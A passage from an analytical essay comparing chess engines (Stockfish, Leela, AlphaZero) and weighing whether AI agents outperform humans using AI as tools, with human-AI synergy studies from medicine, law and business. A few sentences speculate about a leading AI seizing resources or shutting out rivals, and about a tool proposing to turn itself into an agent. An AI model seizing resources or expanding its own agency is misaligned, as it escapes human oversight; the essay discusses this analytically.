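| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish, Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 3 Elo |
| 17 | 2020 | Leela, Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17 Elo |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish, Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 Elo |
| 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish, Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 Elo |
| 23 | November 2022 | Stockfish, Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 60 Elo |
| 25 | October 2023 | Stockfish, Leela | 52–48 | 14 Elo |
| 28 | September 2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 57.5–42.5 | 53 Elo |
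| 29 | April 2026 | Stockfish, Reckless | 59–41 | 63 Elo |

By February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Leela was about level with Stockfish. That version of Stockfish was a year newer than the latest one DeepMind had used in its tests. Leela won the next season, and Stockfish took the title back in October 2019.

The finals of 2020 were too close to show which engine was stronger. In season 18, the 95% interval for Stockfish's share of the points runs from about 47% to 60% if the games were independent. (The engines play each opening twice, switching sides, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower.)

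Stockfish was still a classical engine when it won season 18. So two and a half years after AlphaZero's first match, an engine that the commenter counted as non-AI was at least competitive with the strongest public engine of AlphaZero's type.

### How Stockfish got a neural network

Stockfish's developers added a neural evaluation called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") on 6 August 2020. It came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Unlike AlphaZero's network, NNUE is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and it avoids most of the calculation for each position by reusing results from the previous one.

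Each input to the network stands for a particular piece on a particular square, and is either on or off. (In the original design, it also depends on where the king stands.) Every input has its own list of numbers, **w**, which training sets. The first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on, plus a fixed list **b**:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i\ \text{on}} \mathbf{w}_i$$

Suppose a knight moves from g1 to f3. The input for a knight on g1 goes off and the one for a knight on f3 comes on, so the program needs only one subtraction and one addition:

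$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight g1}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{knight f3}}$$

A capture takes one more subtraction. A king move changes most of the inputs, so the program has to add up that side's lists again. A few small layers then turn **a** into a score for the position, which Stockfish uses in the same alpha-beta search as before.

The first networks learned from millions of positions that an engine had already searched to a moderate depth. They learned to predict the search's score from the position alone, without running the search.

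Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as the old one. The better evaluation was worth the loss of speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) gives the results of two tests against the classical evaluation:

- NNUE gained 92.8 Elo over 60,000 games, with one thread and 10 seconds a game plus a tenth of a second per move.
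- It gained 89.5 Elo over 40,000 games, with eight threads and twice as much time.

The margin of error was about 2 Elo in each test.

Leela's volunteers then helped improve Stockfish. In the release notes for Stockfish 14, the developers credit part of its progress to a collaboration with the Leela team, and in the notes for Stockfish 17 they call Leela's open data essential. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. Part of what people learned by copying AlphaZero therefore ended up in a free program for ordinary computers. The developers deleted Stockfish's classical evaluation in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 Elo weaker than NNUE, according to a copy of the project's documentation in the forum thread *SF wiki exploration*.

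### When did a public engine pass AlphaZero?

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 was about 52 Elo in the fairer match. In January 2020, the Stockfish developers put version 11 at 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero, and 50 above version 10. Doggers reports a further gain of 130 Elo from version 11 to version 12 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

If these gains applied fully against AlphaZero, Stockfish 10 would have passed it in November 2018, before the *Science* paper appeared. They probably don't apply fully, so the last column below shows how much of each gain would have to apply against AlphaZero for Stockfish to match it.

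| Version | Released | Gain over Stockfish 8 | Share needed to match AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | November 2018 | about 100 Elo | 52% |
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | about 150 Elo | 35% |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | about 280 Elo | 19% |

Developers measure most of an engine's gains by having a new version play an older one. The two versions share many habits and weaknesses, so the gains are likely to be smaller against a program that plays differently. For example, in DeepMind's extra match, AlphaZero did about as well against the Stockfish of January 2018 as against Stockfish 8, despite more than a year of improvements to Stockfish.

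The tests also use very short games, which produce fewer draws. In the slower NNUE test, 61% of games were drawn, compared with 84% in AlphaZero's main match. If the draw rate rose to 84% and NNUE still won 83% of the remaining games, its lead would fall from 89 Elo to about 37. This is only an illustration, because a stronger engine may win a larger share of the decisive games when it has more time.

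Measured by speed, AlphaZero's lead may have been worth more than three years of Stockfish's later progress. AlphaZero matched Stockfish 8 with between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time. The Stockfish developers say that upgrading from version 14 to version 17, released about three years later, lets someone analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. However, Stockfish probably improved unusually fast in 2020 because of NNUE.

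A public engine therefore most likely passed AlphaZero in 2019 or 2020. Leela's results point to the earlier part of that range, and the speed comparison points to the later part. Stockfish 12 would have fallen short only if less than a fifth of its measured gain carried over, so a date after 2020 is possible but unlikely. This estimate applies to the version of AlphaZero that DeepMind described in 2018. If DeepMind kept improving it privately, its lead may have lasted longer.

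### How much further have public engines come?

Public engines have continued to improve quickly. In 2021, the Stockfish developers said version 14 was at least 400 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, which is a gain of about 80 Elo a year. At that rate, making up AlphaZero's 52 Elo lead would take about eight months.

Later gains have been smaller but steady. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo over version 15, and Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 over version 16. Version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, according to Stockfish's release notes. The latest major release is version 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. The Stockfish developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18.

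These four figures add up to 186 Elo, but that isn't how far Stockfish 19 would finish ahead of Stockfish 15 in a match at long time limits. "Up to" means each figure is the best of several tests. Adding Stockfish 16.1's 27 Elo would count that gain twice, because version 17's 46 already includes it.

The championship is a useful check because Stockfish has to play other engines there. Stockfish has won 12 seasons in a row, but its lead over Leela was only about 53 Elo in 2025, compared with 24 in the summer of 2020. Between those dates, NNUE and versions 16 and 17 alone added more than 180 Elo, according to Stockfish's developers. Either Leela improved nearly as fast or much of Stockfish's gain didn't carry over to games against Leela, and the finals results aren't enough to tell which. Even the 2025 lead is uncertain, since the Leela Chess Zero project's estimate of a similar lead in the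 2024 final was 49 Elo with an error of 49.

Players who use the same program don't always get the same strength, because strength also depends on hardware. For the 2024 final, Leela ran on two data-centre graphics cards and 52 processor cores, which few players have at home. Stockfish depends less on special hardware. Its developers estimated that even version 11, on a four-core computer, would be an even match for the human world champion if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time.

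### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also benefit from a strong system by learning from it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero's network that were absent from human games, then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated an idea, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally tried to solve new ones. All four did better after the training.

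Four grandmasters are too few to show how much other players would benefit, and solving selected positions is easier than recognising the same idea during a game. The grandmasters also had no engine to help them in the final test, so the study measured how much they improved on their own, not their synergy with an engine. That improvement would have to be enormous to matter against an engine hundreds of rating points stronger. For someone who also has an engine, the new ideas help only if they make that person better at knowing when to override it.

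The study also depended on access to AlphaZero, which its DeepMind co-authors had and the public did not.

### What kept the wait short?

Grace's premise held up well in chess. People got a tool about as strong as AlphaZero within a few years, and they already had Stockfish, which was only modestly weaker.

Publicly available engines caught up partly because DeepMind described AlphaZero's method in enough detail for others to copy it. The Leela and Stockfish projects then shared their code and data. Donated computing also helped. Stockfish's volunteers test proposed changes on a shared network, and in 2019 one contributor connected a whole data centre to it. At its peak that year, the network had 17,466 cores and played 25,600 games a minute, according to the Stockfish developers.

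If DeepMind had kept the method secret, people would probably still have caught up with AlphaZero, because Stockfish 11 made its 150-Elo gain without a neural network. Later gains might have taken longer, although NNUE came from shogi programmers and could have reached chess anyway. Secrecy would matter far more if there were no other way to reach the same strength. The public would then have to wait until somebody rediscovered or leaked the method, while its owner could keep improving the system.

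AlphaZero's victories gave DeepMind no power to stop anyone from improving Stockfish, and every new game started from the same position. If the first system to get ahead could instead seize resources or shut out its rivals, even a short wait for an equivalent tool would be dangerous. People might get one a year later, as Grace assumes, and find that the contest was already over. Whether a year was long enough for that would depend on the size of the lead, and a lead of 52 Elo would have left people with Stockfish plenty of chances to resist.

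## Was AlphaZero an agent and Stockfish a tool?

AlphaZero was no more an agent than Stockfish in any sense that explains the result of their matches. Both programs played their own moves, which they picked using scores they calculated, and neither had a goal outside the game. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while people wrote and tuned Stockfish 8's scoring method. This difference may explain part of AlphaZero's lead, but it doesn't determine whether a program is an agent or a tool, because a person can take advice from a program developed either way.

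### Four senses of "agent"

| Sense of "agent" | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out its own moves | Yes in a match, no in analysis | Yes in a match, no in analysis |
| Selects actions to maximise a score | Yes | Yes |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Pursues goals beyond the game | No | No |

Whether an engine carries out its own moves depends on the software around it. Most engines send their chosen move as text to a separate program, which either shows it to a person or plays it. Karnofsky used this last step, showing the move or playing it, to separate tools from agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he names Rybka as a tool and adds that some programs also have an "agent mode", as IBM's Watson did when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Rybka filled both roles in the second PAL/CSS tournament,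 where it advised its author and also competed unaided.

Selecting actions by score doesn't separate AlphaZero from Stockfish either, because each picks its move from the results of its search. It also doesn't separate agents from tools, because on Karnofsky's definition both start by calculating the best action.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. AlphaZero learned this way and Stockfish 8 did not. Stockfish's volunteers did test proposed changes by having the program play games, so the project as a whole also learned from wins and losses. But people supplied the ideas, and the program itself did no learning.

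The fourth sense is the closest to what worries people about advanced AI. A chess engine can choose only among legal moves. AlphaZero couldn't have tried to take over Stockfish's processors, because its search included no such option and its training didn't reward one. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan to reach some goal may propose turning itself into an agent, because a capable AI is one of the most useful resources its owner has. That argument applies only to a system whose plans cover the real world and the system itself, and a chess engine plans only chess moves.

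Some people use "agent" more loosely, for anything whose behaviour is easier to predict from a goal than from its inner workings. Stockfish and AlphaZero both qualify, because an ordinary player can predict that they will win without being able to predict their moves.

The commenter's example could therefore be relevant to agency only through the third row. If reinforcement learning produces much stronger systems than other methods do, people who want the best tools may have to start by training agents. Gwern makes a general argument of this kind.

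### Which parts of Gwern's case does AlphaZero illustrate?

Gwern's case starts from the claim that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. This gives agents no advantage in chess, because the same engine can recommend moves or play them equally well.

He uses team chess as an example of a person in the loop adding errors. By his account, grandmasters first chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders, then later mostly picked among moves that engines suggested. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. The trend he describes seems right, but 2007 looks early, since teams still seemed slightly ahead of unaided engines in the Freestyle Battle of 2014.

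His most original argument, about learning, is that a system that makes good choices about its own computation and training should give better answers, even if people want only answers from it. The table applies this argument to the two programs as they were in the 2018 match.

| What the program could choose for itself | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which continuations to examine | Yes | Yes |
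| How long to think about a move | No, it followed a fixed rule | Yes |
| The games it learned from | Yes, through self-play | No |
| Its own design | No | No |

Both programs concentrated their search on promising moves, but Stockfish was more flexible in how it used its time. So if choosing one's own computation is a mark of agency, Stockfish showed more agency than AlphaZero in its use of time, though it lost.

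Self-play is the part of Gwern's argument that AlphaZero illustrates well. His example is AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind Go program, which became about as good as a professional by learning to predict moves in human games, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play took it into positions that never occurred in the human games and focused its learning on useful positions. Gwern points out that a program studying randomly generated boards would spend most of its effort on positions that no good player would reach. A program that learns from its own games trains on the positions that matter at its current level, and on harder ones as it improves.

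(AlphaZero didn't exercise every kind of choice over data that Gwern has in mind. He also describes systems that ask for whichever example would teach them the most. AlphaZero was trying to win its training games, and the useful data came as a by-product.)

All of this happens before the match. Self-play made the network better at judging positions, and that judgement is just as available to someone who asks for advice. Leela Chess Zero learned in the same way, and people analyse their games with it. Gwern might answer that such an adviser is really an agent that someone has chosen to restrict. That seems a fair description, but it doesn't weaken Grace's argument, which depends on people having the ability in a form they can use, whether or not agency helped produce it.

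Grace worried that some abilities might be impossible to train without producing an agent. Something like this may have happened in chess with AlphaZero. It did no harm, because the resulting agent was an agent only at chess and people could immediately use it as a tool.

### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disagrees with Gwern about where most of an AI system's intelligence comes from. His post *gpt as an intelligence forklift* compares a large language model such as GPT to a forklift that a person or an AI agent can drive. The model learned by predicting text and isn't an agent. If the driver gets most of its intelligence from the model, other people and agents can get the same intelligence by using it too. Barak therefore expects many agents with competing aims rather than a single dominant one, though he doesn't claim this would be safer.

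He accepts that people will build agents, but he expects models to learn mostly by prediction. Training a large model takes trillions of small adjustments, far too many if the model had to act in the world and wait for a reward each time.

This reason doesn't apply to chess, where a simulated game takes very little time and the rules determine the reward. Chess should therefore be unusually favourable to Gwern's argument, and it is interesting to see how far a network can get there by learning only from a fixed set of data.

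### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran such an experiment at DeepMind. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 0.05 seconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimate of the chance of winning. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move a in the position s and picks the one with the highest predicted score:

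$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

The network doesn't calculate the opponent's possible replies, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games (a few minutes a side) against people on Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that programs would play out, because the two groups of players have ratings on different scales, or because the network's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs.

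They also held a tournament among several engines, whose ratings can be compared with one another but not with the Lichess figures. For AlphaZero and Leela, the ratings in the no-search column come from using only the part of the network that estimates who will win.

| Program | Source of its training signal | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2024 network | Stockfish 16's scores | 2299 | – |
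| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

The result supports Barak's view in one respect. A network that had never played a training game was about 300 points stronger than AlphaZero's network when neither could search. The comparison is unfair because that network was about ten times larger, but a version with 9 million parameters, about a third of AlphaZero's 27.6 million, scored 2025. So self-play isn't the only way to train a strong chess network. It may still be the better way, given Leela's higher score, although *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) notes that the DeepMind group was trying to copy a search program rather than build the strongest player.

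The data is a problem for Barak's argument because it came from Stockfish, which did the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching on one processor to produce those scores. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher. The experiment moved Stockfish's ability into another form without creating any new ability. Some engine first had to become superhuman through searching, playing, or people testing thousands of changes to it.

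Search during play also helped a lot. AlphaZero gained 478 points from it and Leela 440, with only 400 search steps per move. Gwern would count this as a benefit of letting a system choose what to compute. But a tool could run the same search and recommend a move instead of playing it.

The network did lack the ability to stick to a plan, which an agent ought to have. In a completely won position, several moves got the top score, so the program could start one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next turn, and drift towards a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all had winning chances above 99%, which is a small exception to the claim that the network plays without search. A competent human player could also have supplied the missing persistence, so a person using the network as a tool might do better than the network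 playing by itself, for a reason that has to do with agency.

I think Gwern is closer to right about how systems surpass the best existing data, and Barak is right that a network that doesn't act can hold the finished ability. We can't tell from either claim how much stronger a program becomes when it plays its own moves.

### The comparison that would isolate agency

To measure that, an experimenter would enter the same engine twice, with the same hardware and clock, once playing directly and once advising a person who makes the moves. Training and search would then be the same on both sides. The result would also include the effect of human judgement unless the person always followed the engine's advice, in which case only delay and input errors would separate the two entries. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with a person who always obeys, but we can estimate the result.

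Suppose the person takes five seconds each turn to enter the opponent's move, read the engine's move and play it, and the engine does nothing useful during that time. Over 60 moves, this uses five minutes.

| Time for each side | Total over 60 moves | Share the person uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days for every ten moves (correspondence) | 300 days | 0.001% |
| 3 hours plus 15 seconds a move | 195 minutes | 2.6% |
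| 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move | 105 minutes | 4.8% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 5 minutes | 100% |

DeepMind's tests give a rough exchange rate between time and strength. AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish disappeared when its time fell to somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth, which is 3.3 to 4.9 halvings. Each halving therefore cost about 11 to 16 Elo. If a game allows total time T and the person uses h of it, the loss is roughly

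$$\text{loss} \approx 11 \text{ to } 16 \times \log_2\frac{T}{T-h}$$

For the Freestyle Battle's time limit, the third row, this comes to about 1 Elo. In correspondence chess it is too small to matter.

Input errors probably lowered scores more than delay did. Molina thought accidents had spoiled 15 of the Freestyle Battle's 435 games, and 13 of those accidents were not engine bugs. If each of the 13 lost somebody half a point, the average loss was about 0.0075 points per player per game, or 5 Elo. The figure would be a little higher for entrants who moved by hand, since an engine playing alone doesn't put pieces on the wrong square. Molina may also have missed some cases. Still, delay and input errors together account for perhaps 6 or 7 Elo at that pace, while an overwhelming lead would be at least 400.

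In fast chess, with three minutes plus two seconds a move, a person who took the same five seconds to relay each move would use up all five minutes available in a 60-move game, and would lose on time even if the engine answered instantly. A person who needed only two seconds would leave the engine three of the five minutes, but would make more slips by hurrying. A stronger engine doesn't help much with either problem. Here an agent does have a radical advantage over a person using the same engine as a tool, as Grace expected for brief, fast tasks, and this would be as true of Stockfish 8 as of AlphaZero.

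If a person always plays the engine's move, it is unclear whether the engine is still a tool. *Tools want to become agents* counts always following a tool's advice as an indirect way of making it an agent, and Gwern warns that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to check them. Having someone present who could refuse a move lowers playing strength by six or seven Elo, and it doesn't ensure that they would refuse the right one.

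### Language models that call a chess engine

In some recent experiments, a language model takes the person's place. The model decides when to consult an engine and what to do with the answer, so the whole system is an agent that uses a tool.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, three versions of Stockfish rated 1200, 1800 and 2400. On each turn, GPT-5 chose which version would supply the move. When the researchers described the versions accurately, GPT-5 picked the strongest every time and the system's rating was 2341. When the descriptions didn't mention strength, it picked the strongest only 24.9% of the time, less often than random choice would have, and the system's rating fell to 1572.

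With accurate descriptions, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini did just as well, at 2346. We would expect this from the obedient-person comparison, because the user's own ability hardly matters once they know which tool to trust and always follow it. But access to a strong tool isn't enough. The 2400-rated engine was available in every game, yet GPT-5 rated about 770 points lower when it didn't know which engine that was.

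GPT-5 had trouble working this out from experience. Hallinan and colleagues let it play short stretches of games, study the results and write its own descriptions of the engines. This raised how often it chose the best engine, but only to 29.1%. It described the 2400 version as suited to "stabilization and neutralization" and the 1200 version as good at decisive tactics. The three tools were the same engine at different strengths, so the differences in style it described were probably noise.

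In another test, each of four engines played well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. GPT-5 had exact instructions, including the piece counts that defined each phase, but chose the right engine only 64.4% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how much of an engine's knowledge reaches its user. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, they trained two versions of a language model to work with Leela. One received Leela's top moves and evaluations as text. The other also received a translation of the activity inside Leela's network. The tasks included predicting the moves of human players at a given level, rating puzzles and commenting on games.

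The text-only version followed Leela's first choice in 62–76% of cases, whatever the task, which is a poor way to predict a club player's moves. The version with access to Leela's internal activity consulted the engine and then departed from its advice most often when it was imitating people. It matched 53% of human moves, against 45% for the text-only version. The gap was much wider when the models had to rank puzzles by how interesting people found them. The text-only version's ranking barely correlated with the human one (0.08), while the other version's correlation was 0.52.

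This suggests an advantage for AI agents that Grace's calculator example doesn't capture. People read an engine's output as moves and numbers on a screen, while a suitably trained model can take in more of what the engine has computed. Harini and colleagues didn't test whether this wins more games, and there is reason to doubt that it would help much, since the best move fits into a few characters of text. Someone who only wants to win loses little by reading the move off a screen, but someone who wants to know why it is good loses more.

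## Does the chess result carry over to other kinds of work?

The chess result carries over in part. In other fields, as in chess, a person seldom improves on a machine that is clearly better at the task. But in most experiments, people working with AI fall further short of the machine alone than experienced chess teams do, and in a few recent studies the team beat the AI working alone.

### What chess offers a machine working alone

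Five features of chess help an engine that plays without a person. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, everyone agrees what counts as winning, practice games take almost no resources, and a human partner would know no relevant facts that the engine lacks.

Fixed rules make long plans reliable. A chess engine can compute exactly which position follows each move, so it can look twenty moves ahead without any errors about what the pieces can do. A program that plans a product launch has to predict how each step will turn out. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right and the whole plan depends on all of them, a 20-step plan works 82% of the time and a 50-step plan 61%. Such plans need correcting along the way, and a person who notices that circumstances have changed can help. But people's predictions go wrong too, so the lack of fixed rules makes the machine's plans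 less reliable but doesn't improve the human's.

Hidden information has a similar effect. In a negotiation, the best offer depends on what the other side would accept. Both the person and the machine have to guess this, and the machine's guess may be better. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest using chess variants with hidden information to study such problems.

The person's position is much stronger if they have relevant information that the machine lacks. Suppose a medical system recommends the wrong treatment in 6% of cases, 4% through ordinary mistakes and 2% because of something that only the doctor has noticed, such as how the patient walked into the room. A better model might eliminate the 4%, but it would still get the 2% wrong. In the override model, useful corrections become rarer as the machine improves. Here they would not fall below 2% of cases, and the doctor has a good idea of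 which cases those are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends working out which partner has relevant information that the other lacks. The doctor's advantage lasts until the system receives the same information, for example through typed notes or a camera.

Chess's agreed goal matters because Grace lists knowing the final goal as one of an agent's advantages over a tool. Programmers can state that goal in a line of code. A hospital wants its patients to live longer, suffer less and pay less, and the patients disagree about how to weigh these. Until someone chooses the weights, there is no single score on which the machine can beat the team. But a person who can state the goal completely in advance may be able to leave the rest to an agent, while one who learns what they want only by rejecting drafts stays involved for longer.

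AlphaZero played 44 million practice games. If each had taken a week, as a laboratory experiment might, playing them one after another would have taken about 840,000 years. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results fairly quickly. In mathematics, AI agents are solving several of Paul Erdős's open problems every month. Checking is slower and more expensive in the life sciences, yet the company reports that its model Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Slow or expensive practice therefore seems to delay machines, but not to keep people ahead indefinitely.

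Some research tasks have most of the features of chess. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes one in which a weaker AI model had to train a stronger one, with a single score for how much of a performance gap the training recovered. Human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. The comparison didn't include researchers working with the agents, so it doesn't show how much of the agents' lead such a team would have removed.

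### How much room is there for improvement?

An agent can't be far better than a person with tools at a task the person already does nearly as well as possible. Grace calls the room for improvement "headroom". Her examples of tasks with little headroom include tic-tac-toe, which the best humans already play perfectly, and the design of forks, which she puts at 95% as good as they can be. If a person with tools gets a share q of the value a task could yield, a perfect agent gets 1/q times as much as the person. That is about 1.05 times as much for forks, and twice as much for a task at which people get half the possible value.

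Very hard tasks can lack headroom too. Grace thinks AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but isn't sure, and she mentions chess as a case where theory might show how high ratings can go before play becomes perfect. A chess agent has a great deal of headroom against an unaided human, but the many draws in correspondence chess suggest that it has little against a well-equipped team, at least from the normal starting position. Whether an agent can be far better than people at some other job likewise depends on which tools they already have for it.

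The ratio 1/q understates an agent's advantage when failures do great harm. A perfect agent would succeed only about 1% more often than a person who succeeds 99% of the time, but it would prevent all of that person's failures, which matters a lot if a failure is a plane crash.

Competition can also make a small difference in quality valuable. Grace counts competitive tasks among those with plenty of room for improvement, because being slightly better than an opponent is enough to win, however good both sides are. She adds that the winner of a zero-sum contest gets nothing from it that humans weren't already getting. Chess limits this effect because a slightly weaker player can usually hold a draw. A small disadvantage may matter more in a market where all customers choose the cheapest supplier.

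### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence from outside chess is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone registered their plan in advance and searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

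The researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations, so that they could combine measures such as accuracy and quality.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

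Teams therefore did better than humans alone (augmentation) but, on average, worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (negative synergy). The second row may make teams look slightly worse than they were, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. That bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as the one in the last row.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. Both had the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy.

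| Task | Human | AI | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the bird task, and the team came fairly close to that. On the hotel reviews, at least one would be right 88% of the time, but the team scored only 69%. Replacing the person with a coin flip would still give 86.5%, so most of that 88% doesn't depend on human insight. People who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question can add little beyond knowing when to defer to the AI.

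Grace's argument is about how much of the machine's lead a person can remove by using it. On the hotel reviews, the AI led unaided people by 18 points and the team by 4. Across all the comparisons where the AI was stronger, the team beat the human alone by 0.74 standard deviations and trailed the AI by 0.54. Very roughly, the AI's lead over the human alone was 1.28 standard deviations, and working with the AI removed 58% of it. In chess, experienced teams remove nearly all of an engine's lead.

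Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when choosing a chess move. In tasks where people created something, it averaged +0.19, but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons and the true average could be zero.

### Later experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments classified things or made predictions. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, but most of those papers never tested the AI alone. Its synergy estimate of −0.35 comes from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

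AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

One new finding is that synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a planned division of this kind, too few to tell. The new result is also tentative, because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. It makes sense, but chess offers little chance to benefit from dividing the work, because a team has to agree on one move and the engine is better than the person at nearly every part of choosing it. A report or a software project has parts that different workers can do.

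Practice may be another reason why chess teams lose so little. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the earlier meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants got this feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. Without feedback, people can't easily tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. A freestyle player learns the result of every game and can check any doubtful move afterwards with a longer analysis. So the average experiment may understate what people could do after months with the same system, although the practice would help mainly by teaching them when not to override it.

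### Medicine, law and business

Individual studies vary more than the averages suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, reports a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading language model. The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 therefore raised the doctors' median score by two points, when matching the model would have raised it by 18. This is a problem for Grace's argument because it shows that people with a strong AI tool can still do much worse than the tool does alone.

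The order in which the person and the AI work may partly explain such failures. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes another study of diagnosis, in which doctors and ChatGPT together did better than either alone, but only if ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctor then gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first, the team did worse than ChatGPT alone.

Kahn also reports an experiment with advertisements for beauty products. Ads made entirely by AI did best, with 19% more clicks in an online trial. Ads that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' own work. In chess, it would be very surprising if a human with AI help did worse than an unaided human. The researchers didn't test ads that AI made and people then edited.

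In law, the evaluation company Vals AI compared lawyers with four AI products on legal research. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, had a median score of 69%, and the products scored between 74% and 78%. Critics complained that the test left out several of the best-known legal products. It also didn't include lawyers working with AI, so it measures the gap between lawyers and AI but not whether the two together would do better than either alone.

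Teams did better in two studies from early 2026. One of them, *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested people and a language model on decisions about how much stock to order, with a conventional optimisation program advising both. People who also saw the language model's recommendation scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately, a gain of about 10%. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the study covered only three versions of the problem.

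In the other study, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups searched for creative solutions. Groups that mixed people with AI agents scored 87.8, while groups of a single AI model scored about 65. To see whether having agents with different ideas could explain this gap, the researchers also tested groups that combined two AI models, which scored 72.8. Variety among machines therefore produced some of the improvement, but people added another 15 points. The freestyle chess tournaments had no such control.

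### AI research inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures help show where people still take part, but none of them measures synergy.

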